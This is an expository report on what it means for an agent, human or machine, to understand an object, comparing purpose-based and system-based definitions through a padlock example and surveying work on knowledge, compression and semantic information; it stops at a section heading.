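# What It Means for an Agent to Understand an Object: Meaningful Information, Purposes and Systems of Abstractions

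## What does it mean to say that an agent understands an object?

An agent understands something, such as a machine, a language, a war or another person, when it has made sense of it. The subject is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars of ancient philosophy think Plato's word *episteme* is better translated as "understanding" than as the usual "knowledge". Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the subject much later, to learn what a machine would need beyond the ability to follow instructions.

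This report uses two definitions of understanding. On the purpose definition, an agent understands an object when it has meaningful information about the object for a specific purpose. On the system definition, understanding is a system of linked abstractions that lets the agent tell the object apart from others and relate it to them across contexts and levels. Both definitions sound reasonable and agree in many cases, but the example of a padlock shows where they differ.

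Suppose three people deal with a combination padlock on a shed door. A clerk has memorised its four-digit combination and knows nothing else about padlocks. A locksmith can open it without the combination, fit it to another door and repair it when it jams. A security consultant can do all this, and can also compare the padlock with a deadbolt or a card reader and explain why a strong padlock on a rotten door is a waste of money. Which of them understands the padlock?

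Most people would at first pass over the clerk and then hesitate, because the clerk gets the shed open every morning, probably faster than the locksmith would. If opening the shed is all anyone wants, it is hard to say what the clerk lacks. Ordinary talk is similarly flexible about what counts as understanding a car or a ship. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but be helpless when it breaks down, and a shipyard owner may know exactly what a vessel can do without being able to sail it. De Jong and De Haro (2025) give these examples in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* and conclude that understanding a technology varies with a person's role and goal.

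Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, take the opposing view. Their novice driver knows the rule that you pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. Their mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate to keep the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block it. Only the mechanic, they say, truly understands the engine. For them, competence depends on what an agent succeeds in doing, while understanding depends on how the parts of the agent's mind fit together, so two agents can have the same track record and differ in understanding. The clerk and the locksmith may each have opened the shed two hundred times without a failure, but if the combination changes, only the locksmith can get in.

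An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a clerk, a dog or a computer program. An object is whatever the agent understands or fails to understand, which can be a physical thing, a word, a process or a whole subject. A purpose is the task, or range of tasks, that the agent's information has to serve. Information about an object is meaningful when it affects how well the agent can achieve the purpose. The four digits are therefore meaningful to the clerk, but the padlock's colour would matter only if the door had two padlocks and the clerk had to tell them apart.

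An abstraction groups things by what matters about them and drops the rest. "Padlock" is already an abstraction, since it covers brass and steel padlocks, whether open or shut. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) defines objects themselves this way, as classes of states that differ only in irrelevant details. A pen counts as the same object whatever its exact shape, material or location.

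### Objects, sentences and reasons why

Understanding a padlock is different from understanding a sentence about padlocks. In *Some Perspectives on Understanding in Spoken Interaction*, the linguist Jens Allwood (1986) points out that someone can understand chess without understanding the word "chess". He doubts that anyone could understand the word while understanding nothing about the game.

A person can also know the words of a definition without understanding it. In the working note *understanding and other mental terms* (1984), the AI pioneer John McCarthy uses the example of the textbook definition of a continuous function. A function is continuous at a point if, for every margin ε around the function's value there, there is a distance delta within which the function stays inside that margin. A student can memorise this and have no idea what it means. But if the student is asked to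 prove that the function f(x) = x is continuous at zero and answers "Take delta = ε", McCarthy would credit the student with understanding the definition, even if the student couldn't handle harder cases. On this view, understanding a sentence at least involves being able to draw the sufficiently obvious conclusions from it.

Understanding a theory and using it to understand something else also have different standards when it comes to truth. In *Types of understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Baumberger (2011) observes that a person can understand phlogiston theory, the discarded idea that burning things give off a special substance, without believing it. But nobody can use that theory to understand combustion, because combustion doesn't work that way.

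Understanding an object also differs from understanding why something happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a tumble-dryer that won't run because nobody has plugged it in. Even people who have no idea how a tumble-dryer dries clothes can understand why it isn't working. Epistemologists call the understanding of a thing or subject matter objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's examples of understanding the presidency, the president, or politics.

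Baumberger gives two arguments that objectual understanding is more than a collection of understood reasons. First, a person could have many separate explanations of facts about global warming and still not see how they fit together. Second, some understanding seems to involve no explanations at all. In an example Baumberger takes from the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, eighteenth-century biologists sorted animals into classes by strict standards, without trying to explain anything, and could still use the classes to predict whether a newly discovered species would be warm-blooded. If that was some understanding of the animal kingdom, then grouping things well can supply understanding before anyone knows why the groups hold. This favours the system definition, which requires abstractions and links between them but does not require every link to be an explanation.

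Cognitive scientists use "object understanding" in another sense, to mean an agent's grasp of what physical objects are and how they behave. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) is about this ability, which helps humans and animals predict events, find their way around and use tools. A person needs it to pick up a padlock, but can have it without understanding padlocks.

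### Sánchez Guinea's account

Both definitions come from *On Computable Abstractions* (Sánchez Guinea, 2014), a short, little-known preprint on machines that build their own understanding. It contains definitions and two sketched examples but no experiments, and it leaves the study of applications to later work. The preprint carries little authority on its own, but its ideas are worth attention because better-known accounts share them. Allwood had versions of both definitions decades earlier. Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the connections between pieces of information. Other philosophers tie understanding to what an agent can do with it. For example, *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) defines it as the ability to recognise how an artefact can achieve a practical aim.

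Sánchez Guinea objects that ordinary computers carry out the steps in their programs but never make sense of anything, however much data they process. The paper proposes "abstractional machines", which would perform their tasks by building systems of abstractions out of "computable concepts", roughly the positions that an item can occupy among a machine's own operations. Explaining what such a machine would gain requires an account of understanding, which the paper gives in five remarks.

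Purpose is central to this account of understanding. An agent understands an object when it has information about the object for some specific purpose and also understands that information. Sánchez Guinea means this to apply to living beings in general, which have to make sense of their surroundings to survive.

This definition looks circular because it uses the word "understand". The remark about levels is meant to break the circle. High-level information rests on lower-level information, and the lowest level is primitive information, which the agent either accepts as an axiom or obtains by performing an action it already knows. For example, suppose an agent doesn't know what a pencil is but can slide one thing over another. If it slides the pencil over a piece of paper, it learns that the action can use the pencil and can act on the paper, and that the two things can interact. If it can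 also notice changes in the paper's colour, it begins to form the idea of painting. Similarly, an agent that can only pull and twist could learn a good deal about a padlock, including that pulling the shackle usually has no effect.

Allwood faces nearly the same difficulty. On Allwood's account, to understand new information is to connect it meaningfully with information that the agent already understands, so it is unclear how there could be a first act of understanding. Allwood offers two ways out: either some understanding is innate, or an agent's first perceptions were not acts of understanding and the agent put them to use only later. Sánchez Guinea's known actions resemble the second. This reply stops the regress, but if the bottom level requires only actions that the agent can already perform, then the clerk, who can turn four dials to four digits, has all the understood information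 that the definition requires.

Sánchez Guinea adds that agents make understanding as they need it, and that how much they have depends on what they have to do. For example, a student has sufficient understanding of a topic when able to solve exercises or tests on it. That seems too generous. Queloz and Beckmann note that a person can get perfect marks in an exam and still lack understanding, which is why it takes some skill to set an exam that can't be passed by rote learning. Sánchez Guinea might answer that a student who learns by rote doesn't understand the memorised information. But writing down a remembered answer is also a known action, so it isn't obvious that the definition can exclude this student.

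The idea works better outside exams. A mechanically minded friend tells Allwood that something is wrong with the carburettor, and Allwood gathers only that some part of the motor is faulty. This is enough understanding of what the friend said to take the car to a repair shop, but nowhere near enough to mend it at home.

The same conversation illustrates Sánchez Guinea's account of common understanding, in which two people who communicate need to share a purpose but don't need identical understandings. When one person says "hello" to another, both need only take the word as a greeting, whatever else they associate with it. Likewise, the car gets to the shop even though the friend has a detailed picture of the carburettor and Allwood has almost none. A shared purpose may not always be enough, though. A customer and a locksmith may both want the shed secure and still misunderstand each other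 about which part of the lock has failed.

In Sánchez Guinea's system definition, a person's understanding of an object rests on the ideas the person relates to it and on the relations between those ideas and other objects. These form a system that grows and adapts as the person learns. One abstraction can apply in very different contexts. The idea of an apple covers the English word, written or spoken, the Spanish word "manzana", an apple on a tree and an apple in a picture, so what a person learns in one setting becomes available in the others. The mark "1" is only a mark to someone who has no idea of the number one, but someone who has the idea can take it to stand for a natural number, a real number or the identity element of an algebraic structure, depending on the context.

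### Where the definitions come apart

Sánchez Guinea offers the purpose definition and the system definition as parts of one view, and in the proposed machine they do fit together. Whoever defines the machine gives it a set of tasks. When a task leads the machine to act on an object, the machine describes the object by the part it plays in that action and adds the description to its system. The tasks therefore determine what goes into the system, which in turn supplies the information they require. The locksmith learns in much the same way, building up a connected picture of how padlocks work through years of opening, fitting and mending them, and using it to make the next job easier.

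The clerk shows that an agent can meet the purpose definition with hardly any system of abstractions. Four digits are meaningful information for opening the shed, so by that definition the clerk understands the padlock, at least for that purpose. But the clerk couldn't tell this padlock from another of the same make, or say what it has in common with a suitcase lock.

With one change, the consultant's case also challenges the purpose definition from the opposite direction. Suppose the consultant retires and never again has to open a lock, choose one or advise anybody about one. The consultant still has the whole web of comparisons, but it serves no present purpose. By the system definition, the consultant's understanding is unchanged. A defender of the purpose definition has to say either that the understanding lapsed on the day of retirement, which is hard to believe, or that purposes the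 consultant might one day have also count. The second answer is better, but it weakens the definition a good deal. Almost any information about padlocks could serve some purpose, so a definition that admits every possible purpose excludes very little.

The system definition also has a weakness: it doesn't specify when an agent has enough information. Allwood argues that if good understanding means complete and correct information about a thing and all its relations to other things, and everything is ultimately related to everything else, then a good understanding of a padlock requires information about the whole universe. Nobody except perhaps God would have that. A purpose sets a limit, because the agent has enough information when it can do what it set out to do.

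Allwood also suggests how an agent might get from one kind of understanding to the other. People compare what they needed to know about a thing in different activities and abstract from this an understanding that covers them all. The more activities it covers, the less any single goal matters, and the more it matters that the agent's information is structured like the thing itself. The clerk, the locksmith and the consultant would then be at different points on a scale of how many activities their understanding covers, with the purpose definition describing the low end well and the system definition the high end.

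This is attractive, and probably right about how most people come to understand most things, but it doesn't make the two definitions equivalent. A second clerk with an enormous memory could learn by rote the combinations of ten thousand padlocks and a separate list of steps for every common repair, without connecting any of them. This clerk would serve as many purposes as the locksmith does. But given a padlock that is on none of the lists, the second clerk, unlike the locksmith, would have no knowledge that applies to it.

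## How does understanding differ from memory and knowledge?

The clerk who learned ten thousand combinations and a long list of repairs by rote has an excellent memory, and also seems to know a lot about padlocks. The clerk believes that a certain padlock opens at 4172, the belief is true, and it comes from the manufacturer's records. Most philosophers would call that knowledge. If the clerk still doesn't understand padlocks, then either understanding is something other than knowledge, or the clerk lacks some knowledge that the locksmith has. Philosophers have debated these two possibilities mostly through the example of a house that burned down.

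### The house fire

Pritchard (2009) gives this case in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why, and the owner tells him. The boy now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, so he knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not seem to understand why the house burned down.

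The boy knows the cause but still seems to lack the understanding. This is a counterexample to the view that understanding why something happened is knowing its cause, which Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces back at least to Aristotle. On this view, someone who goes from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why it spilled has gained knowledge of the cause.

The best-known reply is Paulina Sliwa's *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), which defends reductionism, the view that understanding is nothing more than knowledge. On this view, a person understands why something happened if and only if they know why it happened. Sliwa first sets out the steps of the argument from the fire. Father and son both know that faulty wiring caused the fire. They therefore have the same knowledge about why the house burned down, and both know why it did. But only the father understands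 why. The difference must therefore lie in something other than knowledge, which opponents of reductionism variously call an ability or a "grasp" of the explanation.

Sliwa denies that father and son have the same knowledge. The father already knew that people burn houses down for the insurance money, that heaters set fire to curtains, and that frayed cables throw sparks. The boy knew roughly that people start some fires and that others just happen. So they learned different things from the words "faulty wiring". The father could rule out arson, the heater and a forgotten candle, and was left wondering whether a fuse or a cable was at fault. The boy could perhaps conclude that nobody started the fire on purpose, but he couldn't rule out that the vacuum cleaner had exploded. On this view, the father understands the fire better because he knows more about it, and understanding comes in degrees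 because a person can know more or less about something.

Many people will still feel that the boy has no understanding at all. Sliwa answers that they are imagining a boy who has no idea what faulty wiring is, and that such a boy doesn't know that faulty wiring caused the fire either. He knows only that the sentence "faulty wiring caused the fire" is true, like a student who can recite the definition of continuity without knowing what it means.

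This is a good reply, but it relies on a demanding sense of "know". Suppose the boy memorizes a whole chapter on domestic wiring that covers frayed insulation, sparks and dry timber. He now has many more true sentences from a reliable source, but may understand the fire no better than before. Sliwa can again reply that the boy knows only that the sentences are true. But then knowing what a sentence says, as opposed to knowing that it is true, plays the role that the other side gives to grasping. The reduction therefore works if, and only if, knowledge is too demanding to be acquired by rote.

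Opponents also argue that people can understand without knowing. Suppose the homeowner learns about the wiring from the fire officer, but could just as easily have asked a bystander who would have got it wrong. Many philosophers think such luck rules out knowledge. Pritchard thinks it doesn't rule out understanding, and so holds in *Knowledge and understanding* (2014) that each can occur without the other. Sliwa answers with a detective who is about to charge the wrong man and notices the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it. The detective was lucky to find the clue, but surely knows who did it. It also sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but doesn't know why.

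Ordinary speech may be a poor guide here. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, suggests that the surgeon sentence sounds wrong because speakers usually assume that understanding and knowing are the same. On this view, the assumption is false, but people make it because the two normally occur together. That is possible, but a theory is harder to accept if it implies that nearly everyone is mistaken about their own words.

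Palmira also attacks a later version of Sliwa's view, according to which a person understands why something is so when they have enough knowledge of why it is so. How much is enough depends on the context, and how much knowledge a person has depends on which possibilities they can recognise and rule out. Palmira argues that to rule out the possibilities that matter in a context, a person must know enough about that context. How much is enough then depends on a further context, which the person must also know enough about, and so on without end.

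The regress argument isn't very convincing, because it assumes that anyone who considers the right possibilities without knowing about the context does so by luck. A locksmith faced with a jammed padlock considers rust before sabotage because of training, without first studying what sort of situation it is. But if training picks out the possibilities worth considering, then part of what makes the locksmith good at understanding padlocks is a skill, which is roughly what the reductionist's opponents claim.

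### More knowledge or better connected knowledge

The clerk with the enormous memory may have more items of knowledge than the locksmith, so understanding takes more than quantity. Kelp, in *Understanding Phenomena*, therefore also considers how well the knowledge is connected. The clerk's knowledge covers a lot but is poorly connected. On Kelp's account, a person whose knowledge of something is fully comprehensive and maximally well connected understands it as well as possible. Everyone else understands it to the degree that they approach this maximum, and the context determines how close they must come before we simply say that they understand it.

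The philosopher Kareem Khalifa also explains degrees of understanding by their distance from a maximum, but identifies the maximum with knowing the best explanation. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, finds Kelp's account more promising. If people can understand some things that have no explanation, then knowing the best explanation can't be the best understanding of those things. Baumberger also doubts that one maximum applies in every context, and prefers to assess understanding directly on several scales: how well the agent can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well the agent can justify relying on it.

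Kelp's account is close to the system definition but uses known facts in place of abstractions. It also makes the dispute over reduction seem smaller. A reductionist who requires well-connected knowledge and an opponent who requires knowledge plus a grasp of the connections will agree about the boy, the clerk and the locksmith. They disagree about whether being able to make the connections is itself a kind of knowledge, which matters little for finding out whether a given agent understands something.

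### Explaining the explanation

If a neighbour asks why the house burned down, both father and son can say "faulty wiring". If the neighbour then asks why faulty wiring should burn down a house, only the father can answer. The logician Yu Wei has built a formal system on this idea. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) treats knowing why as the lowest level of understanding and ordinary understanding as the next level up.

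The system starts with the standard logical treatment of knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever holds in every situation that the agent can't rule out. Knowing why something holds also requires the same explanation to be available to the agent in all of those situations. An investigator who has narrowed the cause of a forest fire down to lightning or arson has a different explanation for each possibility, and so doesn't yet know why the forest burned.

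In an earlier version of the logic, ordinary understanding required two explanations: one of the fact itself, and another of why the first explains it. The 2026 version instead gives each explanation a numerical grade. An agent understands why something is so at level n when one explanation of grade n or higher is available in every situation the agent can't rule out. Level 1 is knowing why, and level 2 is everyday understanding, which includes an explanation of the explanation. Some higher level represents a typical scientist's understanding, and ideal understanding means meeting the standard at every finite level. An agent who meets the standard at one level also meets it at all lower levels, and every level requires knowing that the thing is so.

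Wei's example is the question of why the Earth orbits the Sun. "The Sun's gravity keeps it going around" is a good enough answer in a primary school. An undergraduate seminar requires a fuller explanation, and a panel of astrophysicists may require a fuller one than the undergraduate can give. A child who moved from the school to the seminar would understand just as much but face a higher standard. The logic can also compare two agents. One understands a fact better than another if the first agent's highest level is higher and the second at least knows the fact. This covers the father and the son, as well as the son and a neighbour who knows only that the house burned down.

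Wei proves that the rules of the system are sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, and complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of assumptions has a proof. If the number of levels is capped and a modest condition holds on which truths count as self-evident, a mechanical procedure can decide whether any formula is valid. Completeness is harder to achieve with ideal understanding. The claim that Ann understands a fact better than Bob is consistent with any finite number of the claims that Bob understands it at level 1, at level 2, and so on, since Ann can always be one level ahead, but it is inconsistent with all of them together, because no level is above all the others. No ordinary system of finite proofs can therefore capture everything that follows in the full language, so Wei adds a rule that takes infinitely many premises.

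Wei doesn't define what makes one standard higher than another. It might be how specific an explanation is, how well it fits with other knowledge, or how well it holds up when circumstances change. Wei takes the grades as given and works out what follows from them. Some of the results are odd. An agent can join two explanations with "or", and the joint explanation always gets a lower grade than either part because it no longer picks out the cause. But if the lightning and arson explanations both have grade 2, the joint explanation can have grade 1, and the investigator then counts as knowing why the forest burned without knowing whether it was lightning or arson.

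A more serious limitation of Wei's logic is that an agent who understands why one thing is so, and understands at the same level why that thing would lead to another, automatically understands why the other is so. Real people often understand both and never put them together. Baumberger's earlier example of someone who has many separate explanations about global warming, but can't see how they fit, is such a case. By the system definition that person fails to understand, but the logic can't represent this failure. It also doesn't distinguish the father from a boy who has memorised the answers to both of the neighbour's questions.

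### Lists and rules

Understanding something always involves remembering something, so memory is a problem only when rote memory replaces understanding. *The Unity of Understanding* (Bengson, 2017) lists features that any theory of understanding should respect, several of which contrast understanding with rote memory. For example, understanding is more intelligent than memorisation and has an order that a miscellaneous list lacks. It is less clear how valuable that order is when the list gives better answers.

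Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two computer systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. The formula captures how distance depends on time, which the table contains at best implicitly. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, for example, it gives no distance for a fall of two and a half seconds, while the formula gives about 30.6 metres. Someone who equates understanding with good performance will nevertheless credit the first system with the deeper understanding of falling objects.

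There is a way to measure the difference, which statisticians call minimum description length. Call the data D and a proposed rule H, and let L stand for the length of a description in bits. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the test in this form: a rule captures real structure in the data only if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D).

Here L(H) is the length of the rule, L(D|H) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from the rule, and L(D) is the length of the plain list. A rule is better than a list when the rule and its exceptions together are shorter than the list.

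A list of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The largest sum is 198, and 8 bits can distinguish 256 values, so 8 bits per sum are enough and the whole list takes 80,000 bits. A two-line computer program that runs through the pairs and prints each sum needs about fifty characters, or about 400 bits at 8 bits a character. The program makes no mistakes, so L(D|H) is zero, and the test compares 400 bits with 80,000. The programming language already contains addition, but the program would still be far shorter than the list if it needed another 4,000 bits of instructions for adding digits and carrying.

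A pupil who notices only that order doesn't matter, so that 3 + 8 is the same as 8 + 3, can store less than the full list without knowing how to add. This pupil has found some of the structure but missed most of it, and still needs 5,050 sums, or 40,400 bits, plus a few more bits for the rule about order. If the exercise grows to the numbers from 0 to 999, the full list grows to a million sums of 11 bits each, while the program grows by two characters. Freeborn's mark of a memoriser is that the description gets longer with the amount of data, even when the pattern in the data gets no more complicated.

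The term L(D|H) matters when the data contain errors. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 printed sums are misprints. Correcting the program's output to match the page takes 14 bits to locate each misprint and 8 bits to specify it, or 2,200 bits in all. The program and its corrections still take only about 2,600 bits. A pupil who memorised the misprinted page would score 100% on it, and a pupil who can add would score 99%. But on a second page with 100 different misprints, the pupil who memorised the first page would make about 200 mistakes, having learned its misprints along with the correct sums, while the pupil who can add would make 100.

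The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is compression of this sort. As Wei summarises the view, to understand something is to have a compact representation of its relevant structure that one can use to recover information about it, rather than a long store of disconnected facts. This fits the system definition well, because an abstraction compresses by dropping the details that don't matter.

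On this view, there is nothing to understand in the clerk's combinations if the manufacturer sets them at random. No rule is shorter than the list, so even a locksmith who wants all ten thousand has to memorize them. The repairs are different because a few facts about springs, shackles and rust explain all of them, and a clerk who has memorized each repair separately has missed those facts.

Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. A laptop can compress a repair manual into a much smaller file without understanding any of it. Or suppose a pupil has seen only the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 99 + 99. The rule "double the first number" fits all hundred and is just as short as "add the two numbers", so description length doesn't distinguish them, but a pupil who doubles will say that 3 + 8 is 6. Freeborn's example is an image classifier that learns to recognise things by their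 texture or background, because these happened to go with the right answer in the training pictures. Engineers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut compresses the examples, but it relies on a pattern in the examples rather than in the things they are about.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn tries to say what else an agent needs. Freeborn developed the account to assess neural networks, and deliberately kept it modest, leaving out consciousness and language so that it can apply to machines. On this account, an agent understands a property of a system, such as the shape of the planets' orbits, insofar as four conditions hold. The agent must contain an adequate model of some aspect of the system, and the model must track the property without memorising it. Bridge principles must connect the model to the system, and the agent must be able to use the model to derive facts about the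 property, at least approximately.

Requiring an adequate model excludes people who are right by luck or on someone else's word. A gambler who guesses five winners in a row has no model of the horses, and the boy with his "faulty wiring" has no model of what wires do. A model is adequate if it is good enough for what the agent uses it for. It may simplify or even misrepresent the system, but its predictions must be accurate enough, and they must be accurate because the model captures something about the system.

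To exclude memorisers, Freeborn proposes changing features that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether the answer stays the same. A system that recognises cats should still find the cat in a photograph when the lighting is dimmer. The same test can detect shortcuts. Changing 4 + 4 to 3 + 5 leaves the sum the same, so a pupil who can add still answers 8, but a pupil who got the first sum right by doubling the first number now answers 6.

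Bridge principles, the least familiar part, are the stable links between parts of the model and parts of the thing modelled. Freeborn's example is a physics student who predicts how a sample of barium-137m, an unstable form of barium, decays using the equation dN/dt = −λN, which says that N falls at a rate proportional to N itself. The equation alone could equally describe air leaking out of a tank. It becomes a model of the sample when t is the time on the laboratory clock, N is the expected number of undecayed nuclei, and λ comes from a measurement of barium-137m's half-life. In a machine, the links might be a camera, the steps that turn its picture into numbers, and a fixed rule for reading the output as "cat" or "not a cat".

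This condition excludes false understanding that exists only in an observer's interpretation. With enough ingenuity, someone can read almost any pattern as a model of almost anything. So Freeborn counts a link as the agent's own only if it was in place before the agent gave its answers, works automatically in normal use, and forms part of what the agent can do. If an engineer has to reinterpret the output each time to make it correct, the engineer deserves the credit for the correct answers.

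Requiring derivation excludes agents that hold information they can't use. A tree's rings reliably track each past year's rainfall, but it is the person counting them, not the tree, who works out which summers were dry. Freeborn makes the same point about training a separate program to read facts out of a neural network's internal states. If the program succeeds, that is evidence that the network carries the information, but it doesn't show that the network itself can derive anything from it. The laptop with the zipped repair manual also fails this requirement, since it can unpack the file but can't use it to say why a padlock has jammed.

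An agent can meet these conditions to different degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had superb records of the planets' past positions and could predict their next ones by filling in between the points. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton showed that the ellipse follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss showed why a force might weaken in that way, if it comes from a field that spreads out evenly in three-dimensional space. Wei's levels have some content here, because Kepler, Newton and Gauss each explained what the one before had to accept as a fact, and each explanation covered more cases with fewer assumptions.

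Freeborn's account looks like a version of the system definition, since it requires a model whose structure matches the structure of the thing, but it also depends on purposes in two ways. Whether a model is adequate depends on what the agent uses it for, and Freeborn grants that which changes "shouldn't matter" in the test for memorising must also depend on someone's interests. If nobody will ever ask the pupil for the sum of two different numbers, then doubling the first number is an adequate model of the sums and passes the test.

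## What makes information meaningful, and can it be measured?

If an agent's purpose determines what it needs to know, it also determines which of its information is meaningful. When the purpose is to open a padlock, it is easy to judge that the combination is meaningful and the colour is not. This is harder to judge when an agent holds millions of facts and only some are useful, so a way to count the useful ones would help.

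### Bits and correlations

The usual way of measuring information deliberately leaves out meaning. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) studied how to reproduce at one end of a line a message chosen at the other. Messages often have a meaning, but Shannon called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The equipment has to work for any message someone might send, so the engineer needs to know how many possible messages there are. If all of them are equally likely, the amount of information is the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a choice between two messages takes 1 bit, between four takes 2, and between eight takes 3. Shannon gives the example of a digit wheel on a desk calculator, which has ten positions and stores about 3⅓ bits. The clerk's padlock has four such wheels, so its combination amounts to about 13.3 bits.

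In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* to Shannon's theory, Weaver imagines a line that can carry only two messages, the word "Yes" and the whole King James Bible. Choosing either one amounts to 1 bit. Noise can even increase the information received, because garbled messages are more varied than the originals. Weaver warns that this increase is spurious and that the engineer has to subtract it.

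The same arithmetic can measure how closely two things are correlated. The mutual information between the clerk's memory X and the padlock Y is the number of bits by which knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the clerk remembers x and the padlock is set to y, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if the clerk's memory and the padlock's setting were independent. In that case the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is 0.

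Suppose the clerk also memorises the padlock's serial number, which is four random digits. That adds another 13.3 bits, and the formula counts them the same as the first 13.3, although the serial number doesn't help open the padlock. The formula is also symmetrical, so the padlock has as much information about the clerk as the clerk has about the padlock, even though only the clerk has a goal, which is to get into the shed.

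### What follows for somebody who wants something

In *About Understanding*, a paper on designing general-purpose AI, Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016) argue that meaning depends on someone who wants something. A rock rolling down a mountainside has no meaning in itself, they argue, and neither does the 2 that a computer prints when asked for the square root of 4. But a two-ton rock heading toward you means a good deal to you.

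They define the meaning of a datum for an agent as the set of its implications that are relevant to the agent's goals, given the agent's knowledge and situation. Their example is an announcement that the gate for your holiday flight has closed. The words are the same whichever side of the gate you are on, but you might start crying if you haven't got through. The meaning also depends on what you know. If you know the next flight leaves in a week, you can work out that you have lost half of your two-week holiday. To a cleaner who isn't flying, the announcement may mean nothing.

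This definition is hard to apply because an agent finds implications by deduction and can't know whether one is relevant until it has deduced it. Almost any event has endless implications. The closed gate implies that the ground crew will move on to another aircraft, that the seat by the window will be empty, and that the hotel may give away the room. The traveller cares only about the last, but has to deduce it before recognising that it matters. Thórisson and colleagues conclude that a real agent has to limit both how widely and how far ahead it deduces.

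The meaning an agent finds therefore depends partly on how far it reasons. Since Thórisson and colleagues define implications as computed deductions, the announcement strictly doesn't yet mean a lost hotel room to a traveller who hasn't thought of the hotel. Most people would say it meant this all along and the traveller was slow to notice.

*A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial* (Thórisson and Talevi, 2024) presents a later version of the theory that adds what the agent does next. In this version, new information leads an agent to make predictions, which lead to new or changed goals, which lead to plans. A driver who hears about a pedestrian predicts a collision, decides to avoid it and plans to brake. The paper contrasts this with a parrot that squawks a threat at you. You know what the words mean, but you don't predict any harm, so to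 you the event is only a parrot making an empty threat.

### Scrambling what an agent knows

Neither version of the theory assigns a number to meaningful information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, get one by working out which correlations a system could lose without harm. They call correlations "syntactic information" regardless of their use, and "semantic information" when the system needs them to go on existing.

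The calculation starts by dividing the world into a system and its environment and choosing a period of time. It also requires a viability function, which measures the extent to which the system still exists at the end of that period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy. Entropy is high when the system could be in any of many states, and a living thing can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of its possible states. By one estimate they cite, the ways of arranging the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the ways that make a living one by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

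Low entropy is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same thing either, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. When we can specify the states in which a system can keep itself going, Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow a simpler viability function, the probability that the system is in one of those states.

The next step is to scramble the correlations and see what happens to viability. If someone swapped rocks between fields, about as many would have crumbled into dust a year later as if nobody had touched them. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be much the same after an hour. But birds that have hidden food for the winter, and then find themselves in a random part of the forest, can't find their stores and are more likely to die. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the value of the information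 as the viability that scrambling destroys:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

This is high for the birds and very low for the rocks and hurricanes. It can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

Scrambling everything gives the total value of a system's information but doesn't identify the useful part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore consider partial scrambling, which leaves the system able to distinguish some states of its environment but not others. They choose the partial scrambling that preserves the fewest bits without changing viability. The number of bits left is the amount of semantic information.

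Suppose that food is equally likely to be in any of four places, in a box of any of eight colours, and that the colour has nothing to do with the place. An agent remembers both. The place takes 2 bits and the colour 3, so the agent holds 5 bits. It has time to visit only one place, and it survives if it finds the food there. Taking its chance of survival as its viability gives these results:

| What the agent still remembers | Bits kept | Chance of survival |
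|---|---|---|
| Place and colour | 5 | 1 |
| Place only | 2 | 1 |
| Place, but with two of the four confused | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Only which pair of places | 1 | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 3 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent can lose all 3 bits about colour without harm, but any loss of information about the place lowers its chance of survival. So 2 of its 5 bits are semantic information. Scrambling those 2 bits cuts its chance of survival from 1 to 0.25, so their value is 0.75.

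Some information about food can be useless to the agent that eats it. In a model by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food is in one of five places in a row and the agent starts in the middle one. Knowing the exact place takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food up to one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places, which takes about 1.37 bits.

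The number of meaningful bits also differs from their value to an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy in one of two places. An agent that doesn't know which place finds it half the time, so without that one bit, the agent loses half a million joules on average. Acquiring a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### Foragers and bacteria

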